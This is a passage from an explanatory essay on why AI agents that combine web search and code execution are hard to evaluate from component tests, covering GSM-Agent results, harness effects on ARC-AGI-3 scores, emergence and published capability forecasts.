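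Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two benchmarks published in 2023 and found joint dependencies, steps that need several earlier capabilities together, in 42.6% of them. The rate was 47.4% on ToolBench and 36.5% on TaskBench. An automatic rule identified the dependencies for ToolBench, and Spera accepts that it may count too many or too few. Two people also labelled a tenth of the sequences by hand and largely agreed with each other, but that doesn't show that the rule's results matched theirs. Replications on two more benchmarks were still pending. The follow-up *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the model into the rules of a database language and reuses the same 900 sequences, so it adds no independent evidence about the rate.

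The figure makes it plausible that joint dependencies are common. It doesn't show how often they cause harm, or how often an evaluator who tested the tools separately would have been wrong.

A larger limitation is that the model assumes the list of rules is known. An evaluator with the complete list, including {u₁, u₂} → {f}, could calculate the closure quickly and exactly, and so predict the whole without testing anything. But evaluators usually don't have the list. For example, nobody can look up whether a new AI model copies tariffs from a page into a program reliably enough to find the cheapest one.

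Real agents also differ from the model in two ways. The model's rules always work, whereas an agent may complete a task in 60% of runs. And in the model, adding a capability never reduces what an agent can do, but Akyürek and colleagues found that giving language models web search lowered five of ten scores on professional questions.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on research into disasters such as Chernobyl and the Challenger explosion. They accept that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, but they reject the common view that such accidents are unforeseeable. In the cases they examine, people knew about the hazards beforehand, and organisational or economic pressures kept them from acting. In one example, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The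 tanker's record was poor evidence about the MAX-8, because the MAX-8's version of the subsystem had important differences. Boeing didn't tell pilots about these differences, and fatal crashes followed.

### Good component scores and a worse whole

Component tests can also make an agent look better than it is. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Agent*, showed this with GSM8K, the same school-level word problems that the PAL experiments used. With all the facts in the prompt, these problems are easy for strong models. Zhu and colleagues took the facts out and made the agent look for them:

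1. A language model split each problem into a question and its premises, such as how much flour someone bought.
2. It turned each premise into a longer document, such as a shopping receipt. Names and dates kept problems about different people called Laura from getting mixed up.
3. The researchers kept a problem only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve it from the question and the right documents. This left 7,323 problems.
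4. All 32,315 documents went into one searchable database.
5. The agent received only the question. Each search returned five documents, and the agent could page through up to 100.

In about 30% of the documents, the researchers removed the main character's name from the text, so that an agent couldn't find everything by searching for the name. These are some of the results for a sample of 100 problems:

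| Model | Correct (%) | Found every document (%) | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5 | 53 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 52 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0 | 42 | 7.4 |
| Grok 4 | 53.0 | 42 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3 | 25 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 22 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4 | 8 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 scored about 33 points lower than it did with the documents in its prompt, and some models lost up to 80 points. With 100 problems, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so o3's lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. The loss is far too large for that, though some of it may come from flawed problems, since every model failed the same 12% of the set.

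GPT-5's mathematics score alone overestimates its score on the combined task, but multiplying it by the search success rate gives an underestimate. GPT-5 found all the documents for 52% of the problems and solves nearly all of them when it has the documents, which suggests a score of about 52%. Its actual score was 15 points higher, so it must have answered some questions without all the documents, presumably by inferring or guessing the missing fact.

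Tasks that combine web search and code execution require an agent to work out what information is missing. An ordinary mathematics test doesn't measure this skill, because whoever writes a word problem has already chosen the relevant facts. A test of search doesn't measure it well either if it tells the agent what to find.

To find behaviour that separates better agents from worse ones, Zhu and colleagues sorted the documents into 250 groups by similarity of meaning and matched each search to the nearest group. Each search entered a new group, stayed in the same one, or returned to one the agent had left earlier. For example, an agent might search grocery receipts, learn from a family diary that Laura shops at a particular market, and return to the receipts with a better query. Accuracy was higher for models that returned more often and lower for those that stayed in the same group more often.

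This correlation is partly built in, because an agent needs at least three tool calls to leave a group and return, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one. But three weaker models barely improved when they were told to keep searching each time they tried to stop, so the number of searches can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also added a "revisit" tool, which worked exactly like the search tool but came with an instruction to use it to return to earlier queries. Across the prompts and tools they tried, those that increased returning the most also increased accuracy the most. This is better evidence, though for two of the four models the added tools did no better than a simple instruction to think more.

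The agents in GSM-Agent could not execute code, so the test combines search with reasoning and doesn't directly measure search combined with code. The models tested are also no longer recent. Kimi K2 got 37.4% of the problems right, but the later Kimi K3 does very well on BrowseComp, so newer agents may lose much less accuracy when they have to find the facts themselves.

Before agents were common, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured a similar shortfall in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested models on questions that combine two facts and on each fact separately. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those where it knows both facts. For GPT-3 models, the gap was about 40% and didn't shrink as the models grew, because their ability to answer single-fact questions improved faster than their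 ability to combine facts. Prompting a model to write out the intermediate steps narrowed the gap.

In other settings, tests of the parts underestimate the whole. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares models that answer a logic puzzle in one go with models that make moves, check the board for broken rules and correct themselves. The loop added about 5 points for models with strong reasoning and as much as 30 points for models without it, so the one-shot score underestimated the weaker models most. The comparison is rough, because the one-shot test used 300 puzzles and the first agent test only 30, but it suggests why no fixed correction to component scores would work. An agent with search and code usually has to find hidden facts, which makes its task harder, and also gets feedback on each move, which makes it easier.

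### What nobody can list

Search and code execution can each be on or off, and the previous section's experiment covers all four combinations. But the tasks, the order and content of the tool calls, and the web are open-ended.

An agent can approach the same task in many ways. If it uses one of the two tools in each of ten rounds, it can order them in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If it picks from just 100 sensible queries or programs in each round, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible runs. Functions that the agent writes or installs during the run add still more. Most of these runs are useless or differ only trivially, so the number exaggerates the difficulty, but there are still too many to check one by one.

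Evaluators therefore test agents on a sample of tasks. A sample can give a good estimate of an agent's average score on similar tasks, but it is a weak guide to rare behaviour. If an agent does nothing dangerous in 300 runs, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an incident (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 dangerous cases daily. The 1% bound also holds only if users' requests resemble the test tasks, and an attacker's requests won't.

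Changes to the web can change what an agent can do, even when its model and harness stay the same. Ordinary software testing has this problem to a lesser degree. If the manufacturer of the old weather logger puts the manual online on Tuesday, the agent can decode a file that it couldn't decode on Monday. The agent can also lose an ability when a page disappears. A test with live search therefore measures what the agent can do on one day. Running the test on a frozen copy of the web makes it reproducible but misses these changes.

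### One model in two harnesses

The harness alone can make the difference between a mediocre score and a nearly perfect one. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, in which the agent has to work out the rules by acting. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for it:

| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score (%) | Cost |
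|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7 | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9 | about $19,000 |

More reasoning can't explain the gap. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the problems it solved in both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

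The two harnesses differ in how they manage the model's context, so this is not evidence about combining search and code. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without accounting for the difference in harness. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its report made the same mistake.

Astra's gain from the adapter was foreseeable, though probably not its size. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations had helped Sol. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

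The performance of coding agents also depends on the harness. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple harness, and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best public harness known to use the same model solved 62.2%. A developer can change a harness in an afternoon, even long after safety testing has ended.

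### Smooth progress behind sudden jumps

*Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that some sudden jumps in ability come from the way people score the task. As Pimpale and colleagues summarise it, an ability that jumps under one measure can rise smoothly under another.

A task with 20 steps illustrates the point. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the success rate for the whole task is p²⁰, where p is the rate for one step:

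| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The ability seems to appear suddenly when evaluators look only at final answers. If they also record individual steps, they will see steady progress and can forecast the rest, which is a good reason to give partial credit in tests. But the forecast depends on the steps being independent, and the earlier retry calculation showed how much results can change when failures share a cause or the agent can detect them.

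Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about emergence as models grow. Joint capabilities are emergent in the engineers' sense, and changing the measure doesn't make them vanish in the same way. Suppose an evaluator awards a third of the marks on the tariff task for finding the prices, a third for totalling the readings and a third for naming the cheapest tariff. An agent with search alone gets 33%, one with code alone gets 33%, and one with both gets 100%. The interaction is then 33 points, whereas it would be 100 if only the final answer counted. Partial credit is useful as a warning because it shows how close each half of the system already is, but the household still gets its answer only from the agent with both tools.

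### Do most combinations involve only a few parts?

Software testers also face too many combinations to test, and have found a practical way round the problem. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied failures in several kinds of program. One setting or a pair of settings triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than six.

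If this holds, testers can skip most combinations. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover all four on/off states of every pair of settings. Such a plan would catch Spera's example, since its only rule involves two capabilities.

For agents, this supports testing tools in pairs and threes before testing larger groups. It helps less with open-ended conditions. A tester can list "search on" and "code on" as settings, but can't list every page the agent might find, such as a device manual. Ordinary software also tends to fail every time under the same conditions, so one test per combination is enough. But if an agent succeeds in only 5% of runs, a tester needs dozens of attempts before expecting to see a success.

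### Forecasts of agent scores and how they fared

The best evidence for predictability comes from people who published forecasts and could turn out to be wrong. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted how well agents would do on three benchmarks in January 2026. They worked in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the release dates of leading models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score:

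rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

(In the first part of the second formula, e is a fitted constant, like c, d and f. In the definition of σ it is the base of natural logarithms.) The curve keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1.

The method was tested by using older models to predict the scores of newer ones, among 38 models with known scores on six other benchmarks. For leading models, the typical error was 9.5 points using the chat rating and 12.5 points when predicting scores directly from the date. A rating based on many benchmarks had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but was not available for enough of the leading models.

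Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. RE-Bench measures research engineering, with 0 for the starting code and 1 for human experts:

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harnesses | Survey median | Actual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
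| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best harnesses was 6 points too high for software and 16 points too low for cybersecurity. On RE-Bench, the formula predicted only a small part of the improvement, since the best score at the end of 2024 was already 0.61. That comparison is a little unfair because the formula used only results from lightly tuned agents, and the final score covers five of the seven tasks. Survey respondents came very close on RE-Bench and made errors similar to the formula's on software and cybersecurity.

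The formula and the survey each predicted more than half of the rise in Cybench scores from 35% to 82% in a year, which is respectable for a fast-moving field. The scenario *AI 2027* was too optimistic about another benchmark. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

The forecasts also show that a simple chat rating helps predict what an agent can do with tools, which counts against the idea that a whole agent is unpredictable in principle. General ability seems to account for much of a model's performance. Pimpale and colleagues cite research in which a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

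But to fit the curve, the formula needed agents' earlier scores on the same benchmark as well as the chat rating, and a newly discovered joint capability has no earlier scores. The forecasts also depended on the harness. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts for simple and highly tuned harnesses were 33 points apart, several times the error of the better forecast. In Pimpale and colleagues' own tests on software and cybersecurity, the agents had two command shells and a file editor but no search tool, so the results don't show whether the method would work for search combined with code.

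Averages are also easier to forecast than single tasks. Pimpale and colleagues report that Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, could predict models' combined performance on a large collection of tasks, but not their performance on individual ones. Safety evaluators often care about an individual task, and an agent's average can rise as expected while one combination, such as finding a method online and running it against a real target, starts to work a year earlier than forecast.

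The survey had a similar result for risks. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk level from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, as a precaution, so the forecasters had to predict the company's judgement as well as a model's ability.

To forecast a joint capability by this method, researchers would need scores from agents with both tools, on the same tasks and in the same harness, over several generations of models. Also testing each generation with search only, code execution only, and neither tool would show whether the interaction between the tools grows as models improve or disappears once they can do the task with one tool.
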